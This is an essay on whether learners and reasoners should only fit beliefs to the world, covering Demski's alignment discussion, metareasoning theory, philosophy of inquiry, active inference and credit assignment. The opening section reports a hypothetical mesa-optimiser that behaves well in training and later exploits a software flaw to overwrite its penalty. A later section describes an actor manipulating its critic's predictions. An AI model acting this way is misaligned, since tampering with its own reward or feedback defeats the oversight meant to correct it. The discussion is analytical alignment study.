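The best objection came from a comment that others in the thread attribute to Wei Dai. Training might produce a network that contains an agent with its own goals, which alignment researchers call a mesa-optimiser. Suppose the agent's goal is for the memory location that holds the penalty to contain a low number. For a long time, the best way to achieve this would be to answer questions well, so training would favour the agent. Once the agent understood the computer it was running on, it might output a string that exploited a software flaw to overwrite the penalty directly.

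A reply in the thread said this was possible but would be very surprising. It argued that inner agents should end up with simple goals that are easy to define in terms of their inputs. Evolution, for example, gave animals an aversion to pain rather than the goal of spreading their DNA, which they would have needed an elaborate theory to understand. Caring about a memory location similarly requires a detailed model of the computer. Dai's side answered that an agent with a simpler goal would do slightly worse on sufficiently varied questions, so enough further training should eventually favour the agent that cared about the memory location.

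Another commenter described how an agent's goal might shift without further training. The agent starts out wanting to give accurate answers and learns that accurate answers always coincide with certain contents of memory. It might then come to treat those memory contents as its goal.

Demski accepted the objection and conceded that myopia may be a weaker condition than changing only the map. The bridge example shows why. Training gradually weakens the manipulative forecast because it worsens the score at eight o'clock. Overwriting the penalty for the present question does not worsen the score on that question, so myopia does not prevent it. Demski had also noted in the post that the argument about parasites may fail for an inner agent, because the rest of the network may know too little to profit from what the agent is doing.

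The reply about simple goals concerns what is likely, but Dai's scenario requires only that the unlikely goal eventually win. A trained network might therefore compare alternative beliefs even though its training procedure does not. We can be confident that the three-hypothesis predictor follows a fixed procedure because a paragraph can describe it completely, but finding out whether a large network does so requires examining its internal workings.

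### Quick processes and reliable ones

People also seem to form many beliefs without weighing options. In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock points out that people can catch a baseball without calculating its trajectory. He attributes this to "quick and inflexible" modules, which have both properties because assumptions about the environment are built into them. People can tell almost at once where a ball will land if nothing interferes with its flight, but if it is going to bounce off a telephone pole, they have to wait to see which way it goes. Pollock thinks such modules also carry out most everyday inductive and probabilistic inference. People use step-by-step reasoning for cases that no module covers, and to check and sometimes override what the modules produce. This is close to Demski's picture of an agent on top of non-agentic infrastructure.

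According to the simple form of Goldman's process reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends on the track record of the process that produced it, so the output of a fixed procedure can be a justified belief. Suppose a birdwatcher recognises warblers by their song and is right 95 times out of 100, but has no idea how she does it. One morning, while reading by an open window, she hears a few notes and finds herself believing that there is a willow warbler outside. On this view her belief is justified, even though she was not trying to find out anything.

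*Epistemic Consequentialism as a Metatheory of Inquiry* (Andersen and Kappel, 2024) describes a dispute among philosophers over whether this makes reliabilism consequentialist. Selim Berker has argued that it does, and that reliabilism is therefore implausible, because consequentialist theories allow unacceptable trade-offs. In a standard example, a truth fairy promises that if you believe that Lake Constance is full of milk, every other belief you ever hold will be true. Believing it would greatly improve your accuracy, but it seems wrong to call the belief justified when you have good reasons to think it false. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Jeffrey Dunn concede that reliabilism is consequentialist in a sense but deny that Berker's objections affect it.

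The defenders seem right about the fairy, at least for the simple version of the theory. A process's track record includes only the beliefs that the process itself produces, which excludes the fairy's gifts. But a milder trade-off remains: when the birdwatcher mistakes a chiffchaff for a willow warbler, her false belief still counts as justified under reliabilism because of all the other times she was right. Most people would not find this objectionable, since they think a justified belief can be false through bad luck.

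Andersen and Kappel say that a belief can be evaluated by how well evidence or a reliable process supports it now, or by the consequences of holding it. The belief about the lake is poorly supported but has good consequences. They also borrow a distinction from ethics between a criterion of rightness, which determines what makes something right, and a decision procedure, which people use to decide what to do. They think that epistemic consequentialism is implausible as a decision procedure but attractive as a criterion for choosing among decision procedures. One of their examples is a doctor who has far more papers on a treatment than she can assess and decides to read only the randomised controlled trials. She ignores some good evidence as a result, but no other available policy would serve her better.

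Even if reliabilism is consequentialist, it is consequentialist only as a criterion for whether a belief is justified. It does not require a birdwatcher to compare anything when she hears a song.

Pollock's objection to reliabilism supports this reading. He argues that reliabilism cannot be a theory of how to reason, because a cognitive system can respond only to its beliefs about how reliable its processes are, not to their actual reliability. He concludes that the theory must be about something else, presumably what knowledge is. A defender of the fixed-procedure view can accept all of this, because on that view a reasoner's procedure only has to be reliable, and the reasoner does not have to consider whether it is.

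### The argument that inference has no truth-aim

Reliabilism is compatible with believers having an aim or having none. Many philosophers think they always have one, and take literally Bernard Williams's remark that belief aims at truth. David Velleman and Ernest Sosa, among others, hold that anyone who makes a judgement is trying to get it right. Vermaire (2024), in *Judgment's aimless heart*, argues that this is a mistake about inference, the step from premises to a new belief.

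Vermaire describes asking a friend, Winifred, to buy gin for a party. She remembers that it is Sunday and that local shops do not sell spirits on Sundays, and she concludes that she cannot buy gin today. Vermaire asks whether she draws that conclusion in order to believe something true.

Vermaire's first premise concerns what it takes to do one thing in order to achieve another. Someone at an auction raises a hand in order to place a bid. Raising it also burns a few calories and may catch the eye of someone across the room, but the bidder is not aiming at either. The bidder is aiming to place a bid because they regard raising a hand as a means to bidding and raise it for that reason. Vermaire concludes that a person rationally aims at a goal in doing something only if they have a belief, or a similar state such as a credence, that represents the action as a means to the goal, and they act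 on it.

The second premise is that inferences lack this basis. Winifred's reasons are about the day of the week and the habits of shopkeepers. None of them is that believing she cannot buy gin would be a good way to believe the truth. She could not have had that reason beforehand, because anyone who thinks that believing a claim would mean believing a truth already accepts the claim. She therefore does not rationally aim at truth in drawing her conclusion. Crediting her with a background belief that links the conclusion to truth would start a regress, because she would have to arrive at that belief too.

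Truth is an unusual goal in this respect. Suppose a billionaire offers a fortune to anyone who believes in an afterlife. A sceptic can see that belief as a way to become rich, but can't see it as a way to believe the truth while remaining a sceptic. The searcher in the coin example was in much the same position, since it needed the answer before it could score any option.

Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way would reject the first premise, because they think reasoners aim at truth simply by being disposed to follow good rules and drop bad ones. Vermaire replies that having a disposition is not enough for having an aim. He is disposed to become drowsy when he inhales chloroform, and if he grew more sensitive to it over the years, his drowsiness would track chloroform more reliably, but he would still not be aiming at anything. He adds that a mere disposition could not explain what philosophers wanted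 the truth-aim to explain, such as why people cannot believe things at will.

The reply is fair as far as it goes, but the two sides may still be disagreeing about words. Vermaire accepts that a gallbladder releases bile in order to aid digestion, in the sense that this is its function, and that natural selection may have given judgement a function too. Someone who means only this by "belief aims at truth" can keep saying it. In the same sense, a trained predictor aims to predict well, because that is its function. Vermaire denies that the aim belongs to the reasoner and guides the step.

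McGrath makes a related argument in *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment*, asking whether people have any aim at all when they judge. According to Vermaire, McGrath's objection relies on judgements being based directly on the evidence for them, whereas his own is about truth in particular and does not depend on that.

Vermaire's argument is also narrower than its title suggests, since it covers only full belief and only the final step of an inference. A reasoner who adopts a plan before the coin lands can still choose it as a means to accuracy, because she need not yet have any view about which credence will turn out best. Vermaire makes the same allowance for everything else that surrounds an inference. Winifred can try to get at the truth by asking herself the question, searching her memory for opening hours and double-checking that it is Sunday. A student solving for x may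 decide to cross-multiply because that usually leads to the right answer, even if she has no idea what the answer is.

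## The view that a reasoner chooses which inference to make next

A student who decides to cross-multiply is choosing a step, not the value of x. In a 1950 passage that Icard (2014) quotes in *The Algorithmic Mind*, Alan Turing observed that a logical system permits a large number of steps at every stage. He thought that choosing among them makes "the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner", but not between a sound and a fallacious one.

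The commenter who answered Demski wanted to describe reasoning as a search through such steps. Metareasoning researchers had worked out this idea in detail decades earlier, starting from a gap in decision theory.

### Savage's bet on a digit of π

In 1967, Leonard Savage imagined a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. Standard decision theory assumes that people act on every logical consequence of what they know. The digit follows from the definition of π, so under the theory the person should bet on the correct one, even if working it out would cost more than the prize. An ideal reasoner of this kind gains nothing from calculation, because it is already certain of anything a calculation could show.

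Calculation has value for everyone else. If the bet pays 10 dollars, guessing one of the ten digits is worth 1 dollar and knowing the digit is worth 10, so it makes sense to pay up to 9 dollars to work it out. Savage wanted the theory to allow for this, but he suspected that the attempt would end in paradox, partly because deciding whether to think also takes thought.

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in the same journal issue that people handle such cases all the time. Scientists often cannot calculate a quantity exactly in a reasonable time, so they estimate it by the Monte Carlo method, averaging the results of many random trials. A scientist might spend ten minutes with a pencil choosing between exact calculation and Monte Carlo, then hours of computer time on the method she chose. Hacking thought it sensible to ignore the ten minutes, since all practical estimates of time and effort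 involve some rounding.

Icard finds this right for the scientist but wants a theory that explains when the cost of deciding is small enough to ignore. He models a scientist who must report whether the roads will be icy. Reporting ice earns 15 if it is right and loses 20 if it is wrong, while reporting no ice earns 10 or loses 25. With even chances, her best guess is to report ice, at an expected value of −2.5. A Monte Carlo run costs 2.5 and makes her report right 75% of the time, for a net value of 1.25. An exact calculation costs the same and would make her right 90% of the time, but there is a 60% chance that it never finishes, so its net value is −0.4. She does best to spend 1 unit finding out whether the exact calculation will finish, and then to pick the method accordingly. This is worth 2.35. (These values follow from Icard's payoffs and probabilities. Some of the totals he prints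 are different, apparently through slips in arithmetic, but finding out first comes out best in his version too.)

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good gave a general reason why information has value. He proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Suppose somebody will choose an act after seeing a piece of evidence e. Whatever e turns out to be, the act that then looks best is at least as good, by her new credences, as the act she would have chosen without looking. Averaging over the possible pieces of evidence gives

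Σ P(e) · max E(U | e) ≥ max E(U)

where E(U) is the expected utility of an act and each maximum is taken over the available acts. The two sides are equal if no evidence would lead her to choose differently.

The theorem has several conditions. She must expect to conditionalise, so that her possible later credences average out to her present ones. The possible pieces of evidence should also exclude one another. Bernhard Salow and Arif Ahmed have argued that the theorem can fail when the evidence doesn't meet this condition. Looking also must not change what she stands to win. If a friend offers her generous odds on a coin toss but withdraws the offer when he sees her peek, she does better not to peek. Icard adds that the theorem can fail for people who have a set of probabilities for a claim instead of a single credence, and that some of them would pay not to learn something.

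Good saw that the same analysis applies when the information comes from thinking. A driver choosing between two highways may have a memory that one of them has roadworks, but it can't affect her choice until she recalls it. Good called credences that change through thought alone "dynamic probabilities". Strictly speaking, they violate the laws of probability, which require a reasoner to be certain of every logical truth from the beginning. Icard treats this problem as separate from the question of when thinking is worthwhile. Writers on this problem often credit Hacking's reply with the first proposed solution, which was to let a reasoner's possibilities include impossible ones, such as worlds where the digit of π is different.

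### Beliefs as states, computations as actions

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned Good's idea into a theory of how machines should choose their computations. In 1991, they defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision if the reasoner performs that computation and then continues in the best possible way, minus whatever is lost by doing all this computing. The reasoner performs whichever computation has the highest value, and when none has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts.

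Later researchers express this as a metalevel Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process models choice over time with a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each step. In the metalevel version in *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017), the states are the reasoner's beliefs and the actions are computations, each with a negative reward. One further action ends deliberation, and its reward is the expected utility of the best decision given the reasoner's current beliefs.

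The reasoner chooses which computation to run, but a fixed procedure, the transition function, determines how its beliefs change in response to the result, usually by conditionalisation. The reasoner cannot choose to adopt a credence of 0.9, because the model includes no such action. AlphaIntegrator divides the work in the same way, with its network choosing each step and its symbolic engine carrying it out.

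For example, a reasoner might have credence 0.6 in a claim and have to answer "true" or "false". It gets 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Before answering, it can run a check that gives the correct verdict 80% of the time. It can run the check more than once, and the errors are independent. Each run deducts 0.05 points.

Without checking, the reasoner should answer "true", with an expected score of 0.60. A check returns "true" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, which raises the credence to 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.857. It returns "false" with probability 0.44, which lowers the credence to 0.12 / 0.44 = 0.273, so the reasoner answers "false" and has a 0.727 chance of being right. With the check, the expected score is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.727 = 0.80, or 0.75 after the 0.05 deduction for checking.

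If the first verdict is "true", a second check seems pointless because it can't change the answer. Another "true" would confirm it, and a "false" would return the credence to 0.6, where the best answer is still "true". The expected score would stay at 0.857, and the reasoner would lose 0.05 by checking. (The second check would have some value for a reasoner trying to reduce its Brier penalty, because the expected penalty on the claim would fall from 0.122 to 0.096.) If the first verdict is "false", a second check could change the answer. It would raise the expected score from 0.727 to 0.80, a gain of about 0.07, which is more than the 0.05 lost by checking.

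But this calculation treats each check as if it were the last. If the second verdict contradicts the first, the credence returns to 0.6, where another check is well worth making. So a check that cannot change the answer by itself might begin a series that does. The table gives expected scores after a first verdict of "true", minus the deduction for any further checks, for a reasoner that plans different numbers of checks ahead.

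| Most further checks considered | Score if it stops now | Score if it checks again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.807 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.850 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.853 |
| 4 | 0.857 | 0.860 |

A reasoner that plans four checks ahead keeps checking where one that plans three ahead would stop. With no limit on planning, the best policy is to check until one verdict leads the other by two. The reasoner then answers correctly 94% of the time after an average of 2.9 checks, for a net score of 0.794. Planning only one check ahead nets 0.790, nearly as much, because each check lowers the score substantially here. If each check lowered it by only 0.01, the one-step reasoner would stop at the same points and net 0.859, while a reasoner that waited for a lead of three would net 0.936.

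The one-step reasoner accepts "true" after a lead of one but "false" only after a lead of two, which makes it a useful test of Demski's worry about reasoners that choose their steps to reach a conclusion they like. Suppose a reasoner adopted this policy because it wanted the claim to be true. It would finish with a credence of 0.857 two times out of three and 0.086 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.6, which is its starting credence. As long as it conditionalises on every verdict, no policy about when to stop can raise its average credence.

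A reasoner that updates properly cannot avoid this by looking only for favourable arguments. It becomes less confident when it fails to find one, and it gives less weight to those it finds because it knows its search was selective. Demski's worry therefore applies to reasoners that forget unwelcome results or fail to allow for their own selectiveness. That probably includes all but the simplest reasoners, since working out how selective one has been is also hard. But the fault would be in how the reasoner updates, and taking away its choice of steps is not the only way to correct that.

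### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The check problem is easy because one number, the lead of one verdict over the other, sums up everything the reasoner has learned. If the reasoner instead had to pick the best of ten options and kept a whole-number lead from −2 to 2 for each, it would have 5¹⁰ possible belief states, nearly ten million. It would need to know which option to check next in each of them.

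Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, cites a proof by Lin and colleagues that, for a general class of problems, optimal metareasoning is harder than optimal reasoning. A reasoner that metareasoned optimally could therefore use more computation than one that did no metareasoning and still reach the same answer. Sezener compares this with training a neural network, where gradient descent often gets better results than Newton's method by making many rough adjustments to the weights in the time Newton's method takes to make fewer, more precise ones.

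Practical programs therefore rely on estimates. The simplest approach is to plan one step ahead, which Callaway and colleagues note works well if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Otherwise it stops too soon. They describe an emergency manager who runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One reassuring simulation may not be enough to justify leaving a city's residents in place, but two might be. A manager who planned only one step ahead could then see no reason to run the first.

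One can also estimate from the opposite extreme, by supposing that the reasoner will later learn everything relevant. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, illustrate the difference with two rooms, one containing two boxes of money and the other five. You choose a room and then open one box. Suppose each box is equally likely to be empty or to hold 100 dollars. A blind pick is worth 50 dollars on average in either room, but if you can look inside all the boxes once you are in the room, the average rises to 75 dollars in the small room and about 97 in the large one.

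The benefit of further thought, before subtracting the penalty for thinking, lies between the one-step estimate and the estimate from full information. After a first verdict of "true" in the check example, these estimates are zero and 0.143. Callaway and colleagues built a program that learns how much weight to give each estimate. They tested it on a problem of when to stop deliberating that was small enough to solve exactly. The program's score was never more than about 5% below the best possible. It beat one-step planning by between 7% and 36% at every penalty level where the best policy made more than one observation.

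Much cruder methods can also help. Icard simulated agents that drew random samples from a model of their situation before making a decision, with a deduction from their payoff for each sample. Among agents that always drew the same number of samples, those that drew two or three did best, with an average payoff of 67.4. Another agent used a five-case rule to set the number of samples according to the size of the deduction. It averaged 68.5, even though Icard deducted the equivalent of an extra sample for using the rule. Icard also reports that Russell and Wefald's search program for the board game Othello, which estimated the value of its computations, was thirteen times as efficient as the standard method.

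Icard's five-case agent looks up a number and draws that many samples, without ever comparing the values of different computations. A reasoner could likewise follow the instruction "check until one verdict leads by two" without knowing why it works. Somebody had to search for that policy, but the reasoner only has to follow it. The view that a reasoner chooses its next inference therefore has two versions. The reasoner might weigh the possible steps as it goes, or it might follow a good policy that makes it behave as if it did. The mathematics of metareasoning describes both equally well.

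### Are rules of inquiry epistemic or practical?

A metalevel decision process measures the benefit of better decisions and the effort of thinking on the same scale. This leaves open whether a person who thinks about the wrong things is failing as a seeker of knowledge or only wasting her time.

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, imagines that she needs to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has. ("Zetetic" means "related to inquiry".) She stands outside Grand Central Station for an hour and counts. She could learn many other things during that hour. If she passed someone walking a dog on her way there, she could infer that the person was not walking a peacock or a polar bear. Each inference would give her knowledge, but making enough of them would ruin the count.

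Friedman proposes that anyone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to do what is necessary to figure it out. Here, that requires her to ignore the polar bear. Yet epistemologists commonly accept that people are always permitted to believe what they have excellent evidence for, and to come to know whatever they are in a position to know. If all these rules are epistemic, they both permit and forbid the same inference. The conflict is worse for philosophers who think people are required to believe what their evidence supports, since Friedman would then have to both count the windows and draw all the other conclusions.

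In terms of metareasoning, the inference about the polar bear takes attention and doesn't help with the count, so its value is negative. That explains why she should skip it, but not whether making it would be an epistemic mistake or a practical one. Friedman thinks her principle is plausibly epistemic because people get from ignorance to knowledge by following it. The principle is advice about means to an end, but some philosophers think every epistemic rule is. They hold that people should follow their evidence because it helps them know more, and they don't conclude that following evidence is merely practical.

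Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, argues that the norms of inquiry are most plausibly practical. Thorstad holds a similar view. According to the introduction to a symposium in Syndicate, Thorstad's view is that epistemic norms apply only to belief, while inquiry is governed by rationality with everything taken into account. This position is supported by the fact that practical reasons bear on inquiry differently from how they bear on belief. For example, wanting a comfortable retirement is a good reason to read about pensions, but no reason to believe that one's pension will be large enough.

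The paper *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering* defends the opposite position, that responding to the evidence one has and gathering more do not differ significantly in normative terms. One of its arguments appeals to how people criticise each other. Someone who reads only one party's leaflets and believes exactly what they support has responded correctly to the evidence in hand, but most people would still find fault with how they form their opinions. *Epistemic practices* (2025) explains both kinds of epistemic norm as the internal rules of certain social practices.

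One can use the metalevel decision process to separate the rules that Friedman finds in conflict. Her principle would concern which computation to perform, and the rules about evidence would concern what to believe after performing it. The inquirer would then do nothing wrong in believing that no polar bear was on the lead, only in stopping to consider it. This division seems reasonable, but Friedman formulates the traditional rules as permissions to form beliefs, and forming a belief takes time. If the demands of inquiry can override those permissions, then people are often not permitted, all things considered, to believe what they have excellent evidence for. Friedman regards that as a significant departure from the usual view.

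In *Interventions in inquiry*, Carr (2025) thinks that inquiry has a distinctive kind of value but denies that this is simply the accuracy of one's future beliefs. Her main example is a biologist who discovers an isolated miniature ecosystem. If the biologist observes it, she will remain unsure about much of its future. If she burns it to ash, she can predict its future almost perfectly. If the goal of inquiry were to maximise expected accuracy, inquiry would require her to burn the ecosystem, and Carr thinks it obviously does not.

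One might object that the fire would make the biologist less accurate about other things, such as how the ecosystem would have developed or what she could have learned from it about general laws. Carr replies by adjusting the example so that much of the ecosystem would have stayed hidden anyway, and there are many others like it from which to learn the laws. In a simpler case, someone wants to know the chance of drawing a blue ball from an urn of blue and white ones. She could watch a series of draws, or pour in blue dye and be certain of the answer.

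Carr's diagnosis is that inquiry aims to discover truths, not to create them. Demski similarly thought that a learner should change its beliefs to fit the world. Carr explores a theory that would explain this aim, but she doesn't endorse it. The theory holds that being accurate about a claim has value for an inquiry only if nothing the inquirer could do would affect the claim's chance of being true. So on this theory, the person with the dye gains nothing of value by being right that the next ball is blue, but would gain something by learning whether the ball would have been blue without the dye.

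The theory has an awkward consequence. Suppose a birdwatcher wants to know where a flock will be next January and could lure it to a sanctuary with food. On this theory, because she could influence the answer, getting it right has no value for her inquiry, even if she leaves the birds alone. She needs to know where they would go under each of her options. This sounds too strict, but it may make little difference in practice, because if she leaves the birds alone and finds out where they go, she also learns where they would go under that option.

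Callaway and colleagues assume that computations have no effects outside the reasoner, so the problem of the biologist who burns down an ecosystem cannot arise in their model. A computation changes the reasoner's beliefs about the ecosystem but not the ecosystem itself. Without that assumption, a reasoner that chose both its inferences and its outward actions for accuracy alone would have a reason to burn the ecosystem down.

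## Whether belief and action can share one goal

Carr's biologist has a reason to burn the ecosystem only if accuracy is all she cares about. An ordinary biologist would leave it alone because she wants it to survive, and she wants accurate beliefs about it partly to protect it. One could therefore give a reasoner a single goal that covers everything it cares about, and treat accurate beliefs as a means to that goal. The reasoner would then need no special rule against making the world easier to predict.

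Demski had practical reasons for wanting this. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, he pointed out that a reasoner has to concentrate on important questions and limit how much computing it does. Accuracy alone gives no basis for choosing important questions over trivial ones, and if the rest of the agent may not interfere with the predictor, it cannot direct the predictor toward the important ones.

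### Beliefs as a means to good results

In classical decision theory, the need for beliefs already follows from the desire for good results. Suppose a street trader can stock umbrellas, ice cream or newspapers. Umbrellas earn 100 dollars if it rains and 20 if it stays dry, ice cream earns 10 or 80, and newspapers earn 50 or 45. Newspapers are not the best choice at any credence in rain, because a stall with half umbrellas and half ice cream would earn 55 or 50, which is more in either case. Umbrellas are the best choice if the trader's credence in rain is above 0.4, and ice cream is the best choice if it is below.

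The complete class theorem shows more generally that, under suitable conditions, any choice that no alternative dominates is also the best choice according to some set of credences. So a trader who wanted only money, and never thought about accuracy, would still have to act as if she had a credence in rain. By Good's theorem, free evidence never lowers her expected earnings, which gives her a reason to read the weather forecast.

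But the theorem allows her any credence. A trader in the Sahara who is certain every day that it will rain, and always stocks umbrellas, satisfies it. To do better, she has to learn from results, and Demski thought this learning posed a problem for the single goal.

### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference goes further and derives perception and action from the same quantity, called free energy. Let q be an animal's credences about the state of its surroundings, and let o be what it observes. Free energy is

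F = D(q, p(· | o)) − ln p(o)

The first term measures how far the animal's credences are from those that conditionalising on o would give, and is zero when they match. The second is surprise, which is large when the animal's model gave the observation a low probability. The animal can reduce the first term through perception, by changing its credences, and the second through action, by changing what it observes.

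Suppose a lizard's model gives a probability of 0.9 to being in the shade and 0.1 to being in the sun. The lizard feels hot 20% of the time in the shade and 80% of the time in the sun. It now feels hot, which had a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 under its model. If it keeps its old credences, its free energy is 1.47. Conditionalising lowers its credence in shade to 0.69 and its free energy to 1.35. If it then crawls somewhere cool and no longer feels hot, an observation with a probability of 0.74, its free energy falls to 0.30.

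The theory treats movement the same way. As the philosopher Andy Clark describes it, the brain predicts the sensations of a moving arm, and the muscles then make the prediction come true. The brain needs no separate system to work out commands.

The problem is that the 0.9 serves both as a desire, because it makes the lizard seek shade, and as the lizard's starting credence that it is in the shade. If the lizard spends half its day in the sun, that credence should be only 0.2 when it feels hot. Instead it is 0.69, because the lizard started out expecting shade. Many current versions of the theory avoid this by storing preferences separately from beliefs about the present. They score a plan by how well its likely observations match the preferences and by how much information it should provide. This seems right, but it restores much of the division between belief and desire that a single quantity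 was supposed to remove, since preferences now affect which plan the lizard chooses but not its credence about shade.

One participant in the alignment debate objected to merging beliefs and desires at all, because a plan can seem desirable without seeming plausible, or the reverse. Demski accepted that active inference was an attempt at a unified theory, but he thought it obscured the problem he cared about more than it solved it, though he was unsure.

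### When updating depends on the utility function

Another comment on Demski's post, apparently by Vanessa Kosoy, claimed that accuracy and utility are no longer separate for agents with "fuzzy" beliefs, because their rule for updating depends on their utility function. The podcast AXRP (2021) credits Kosoy and Alex Appel with developing infra-Bayesianism, a related framework for agents whose environment may match none of their hypotheses. Such an agent uses a range of probabilities and chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected result.

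A betting game shows why the update might involve utility. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the game ends. If not, the player learns that it isn't yellow and bets on whether it is red or black, winning a dollar if she is right.

If a yellow ball pays nothing, she should plan to bet on red. That gives her a 1/3 chance of a dollar whatever the proportions, while planning to bet on black could give her no chance at all. If a yellow ball pays a dollar, she should plan to bet on black. That guarantees her a 2/3 chance, while planning to bet on red could give her only a 1/3 chance, if there are no yellow balls.

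She hears the same words and faces the same bet in both games, but her best plan differs. To follow that plan after hearing "not yellow", she has to remember what yellow would have paid. A player with a single credence for each colour would not need to, because the payment for yellow adds the same amount to the expected value of both plans.

So for some agents, updating beliefs is not fully separable from pursuing a goal. (The comment's writer later admitted having been confused about the exact rule, but the corrected version still uses the utility function.) These agents still can't believe whatever they like, because the rule is fixed in advance and planning for the worst case is close to the opposite of wishful thinking. The argument also applies only to agents that insist on following their earlier plans, and an agent that has since thought harder about its situation may have good reason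 not to.

### "Beliefs are a type of decision"

In a 2024 discussion, Demski gave a simpler reason for thinking that belief and action overlap. He called beliefs "a type of decision" because they affect the world when other people see them and respond, though he said he did not mean to mix beliefs with values. The town council diverted cars because it had read the eight o'clock traffic forecast, although managing traffic was not the predictor's goal.

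The other participant suggested that a system could still be purely epistemic if its training depended only on whether things were true or false, not on whether they were good or bad. Demski thought this was too weak, because such a system could still come to use its predictions as actions. He proposed a stricter definition, under which any part of the system that optimises does so only for accuracy, and only by fitting beliefs to the world. But he did not recommend building such a system, because a widely trusted predictor that ignored its own influence could accidentally make harmful self-fulfilling predictions.

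Both participants were happy with using a goal to choose between equally accurate beliefs. For example, if you expect to stand up, and so stand up, your expectation was accurate, but it would have been just as accurate to expect to stay seated and so stay seated. One of them thought it would be much riskier to use a goal to make a belief less accurate, because training would keep pushing the belief back and might find a way around the change. On this view, a shared goal may be used only to choose between equally accurate beliefs, which is a much smaller role than Demski had hoped for in 2019.

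### The gradient gap

The case for keeping belief and action apart begins with Demski's point that forecasters learn more directly from feedback than people learning to act do. He called this difference the gradient gap, using "gradient" loosely for anything that indicates how to change in order to improve. Someone learning to act does not see what rewards the alternatives would have brought, and may not know which action produced a reward, since a move at step 12 might not be rewarded until step 32.

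A program repeatedly chooses between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 3 and the right lever gives 5, but the program does not have this information. After it pulls the left lever and receives 3, should it pull that lever more often or less?

Actor-critic learning, a common solution in reinforcement learning, adds a predictor. The actor chooses levers and the critic predicts the reward. Once the critic has learned that the average reward is 4, a reward of 3 counts against the left lever and a reward of 5 counts in favour of the right one. The critic improves by comparing its predictions with the actual rewards, so it has a gradient from the start, and it provides one to the actor.

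The arrangement works only if the actor cannot alter the critic's predictions. Suppose the actor could lower the prediction to 1 before pulling the left lever. The reward of 3 would then look like a success, and the program would become more likely to pull the left lever again. An actor trained to beat the predictions would learn to lower them, which is easier than finding the better lever. This is why Demski thought an agent seems to need a protected epistemic layer.

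Researchers had already met something similar in the learning programs that John Holland began designing in the 1970s. These programs consisted of many small rules. A rule that led to a good result earned money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. Other rules then made money by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves. *The Credit Assignment Problem* uses these parasitic rules to warn of what can happen when parts of a system influence how it assigns credit.

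### Learning to act without a predictor

A commenter doubted that learning needs two levels and offered REINFORCE as a counterexample. This method learns from rewards without predicting them, by making whatever the program just did more likely in proportion to the reward. Suppose the program chooses between two levers, and a single weight controls the probability p that it pulls the right-hand one. REINFORCE raises the weight by a multiple of the reward times (1 − p) after a right-hand pull, and lowers it by the same multiple of the reward times p after a left-hand pull.

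When p is 0.5, a pull on the right raises the weight by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 units and a pull on the left lowers it by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 units. Half of the steps go in the wrong direction, but the average change is 0.5 units towards the right lever, so the program learns to prefer it without finding out what reward the other lever would have given.

With a critic that predicts 4, the right lever earns 1 more than expected and the left lever 1 less, and the weight rises by 0.5 units after either pull. The average step is the same as before, but no step goes in the wrong direction. The critic makes learning much faster in this example, but learning was possible without it.

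Demski first answered that REINFORCE depends on dividing experience into episodes, such as single games of chess, and crediting each episode's rewards to the actions in it. The commenter suggested crediting each reward to all earlier actions, with less weight on older actions. Demski considered this a plausible counterexample, since the declining weights could represent how much distant rewards count toward the system's goal. He still suspected that the method requires similar situations to recur often, so that its errors average out.

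Demski also discusses a learner designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which compares its recent rewards with its lifetime average and undoes its latest changes if the recent rewards are lower. Demski likens this to getting amnesia after every rough period. If rewards decline steadily whatever the learner does, it undoes every change and never improves.

Evolution also learns without a separate predictor. Each genome's success at reproducing directly measures how good it is, and many genomes compete at once, so each is tested against alternatives. But an animal cannot learn this way during its own life, because the method requires unsuccessful candidates to die.

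The gradient gap shows that a predictor can save an agent an enormous amount of trial and error. This does not prove that every agent needs a separate layer for beliefs, but an agent that rarely faces the same situation twice may need one in practice.

### Wishful thinking

*Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, describes what could go wrong without the layer. Byrnes imagines a deity who redesigns the brain of a man called Ned so that whenever something really bad happens, the brain adjusts all its connections to make that less likely in future. Ned goes camping in the outback, wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards he finds camping less appealing, as the deity intended. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving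 black shape as a spider.

One can calculate the effect on a single credence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of p that the shape is a spider, and the brain minimises the expected Brier penalty on that claim plus a penalty for fright, kx, which grows with the credence x. The total is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² + kx

and it is smallest at x = p − k/2, as long as that is not below zero. With p = 0.3 and k = 0.4, Ned's credence would be 0.1. If the evidence supported 0.9, it would be 0.7. However good the evidence is, his credence is too low by the same amount.

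A defender of the single goal could reply that fright was the wrong thing to penalise. Ned cares about spider bites, and training that penalised only bites would make him better at recognising spiders. That is true, but bites are rare, and by the time one happens it is too late to run, so a useful brain needs to be alarmed beforehand. If training penalises the alarm, the brain can reduce the penalty by switching the alarm off.

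Byrnes thinks real brains avoid this by training different parts in different ways. On his reading of the neuroscience, early stages of vision and hearing learn purely by prediction, while the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate rewards, seem to do almost no learning. People therefore cannot directly control some of their own reactions. Byrnes knows a narrow footbridge is safe, but his brainstem still reacts as if it were dangerous, and he turns back.

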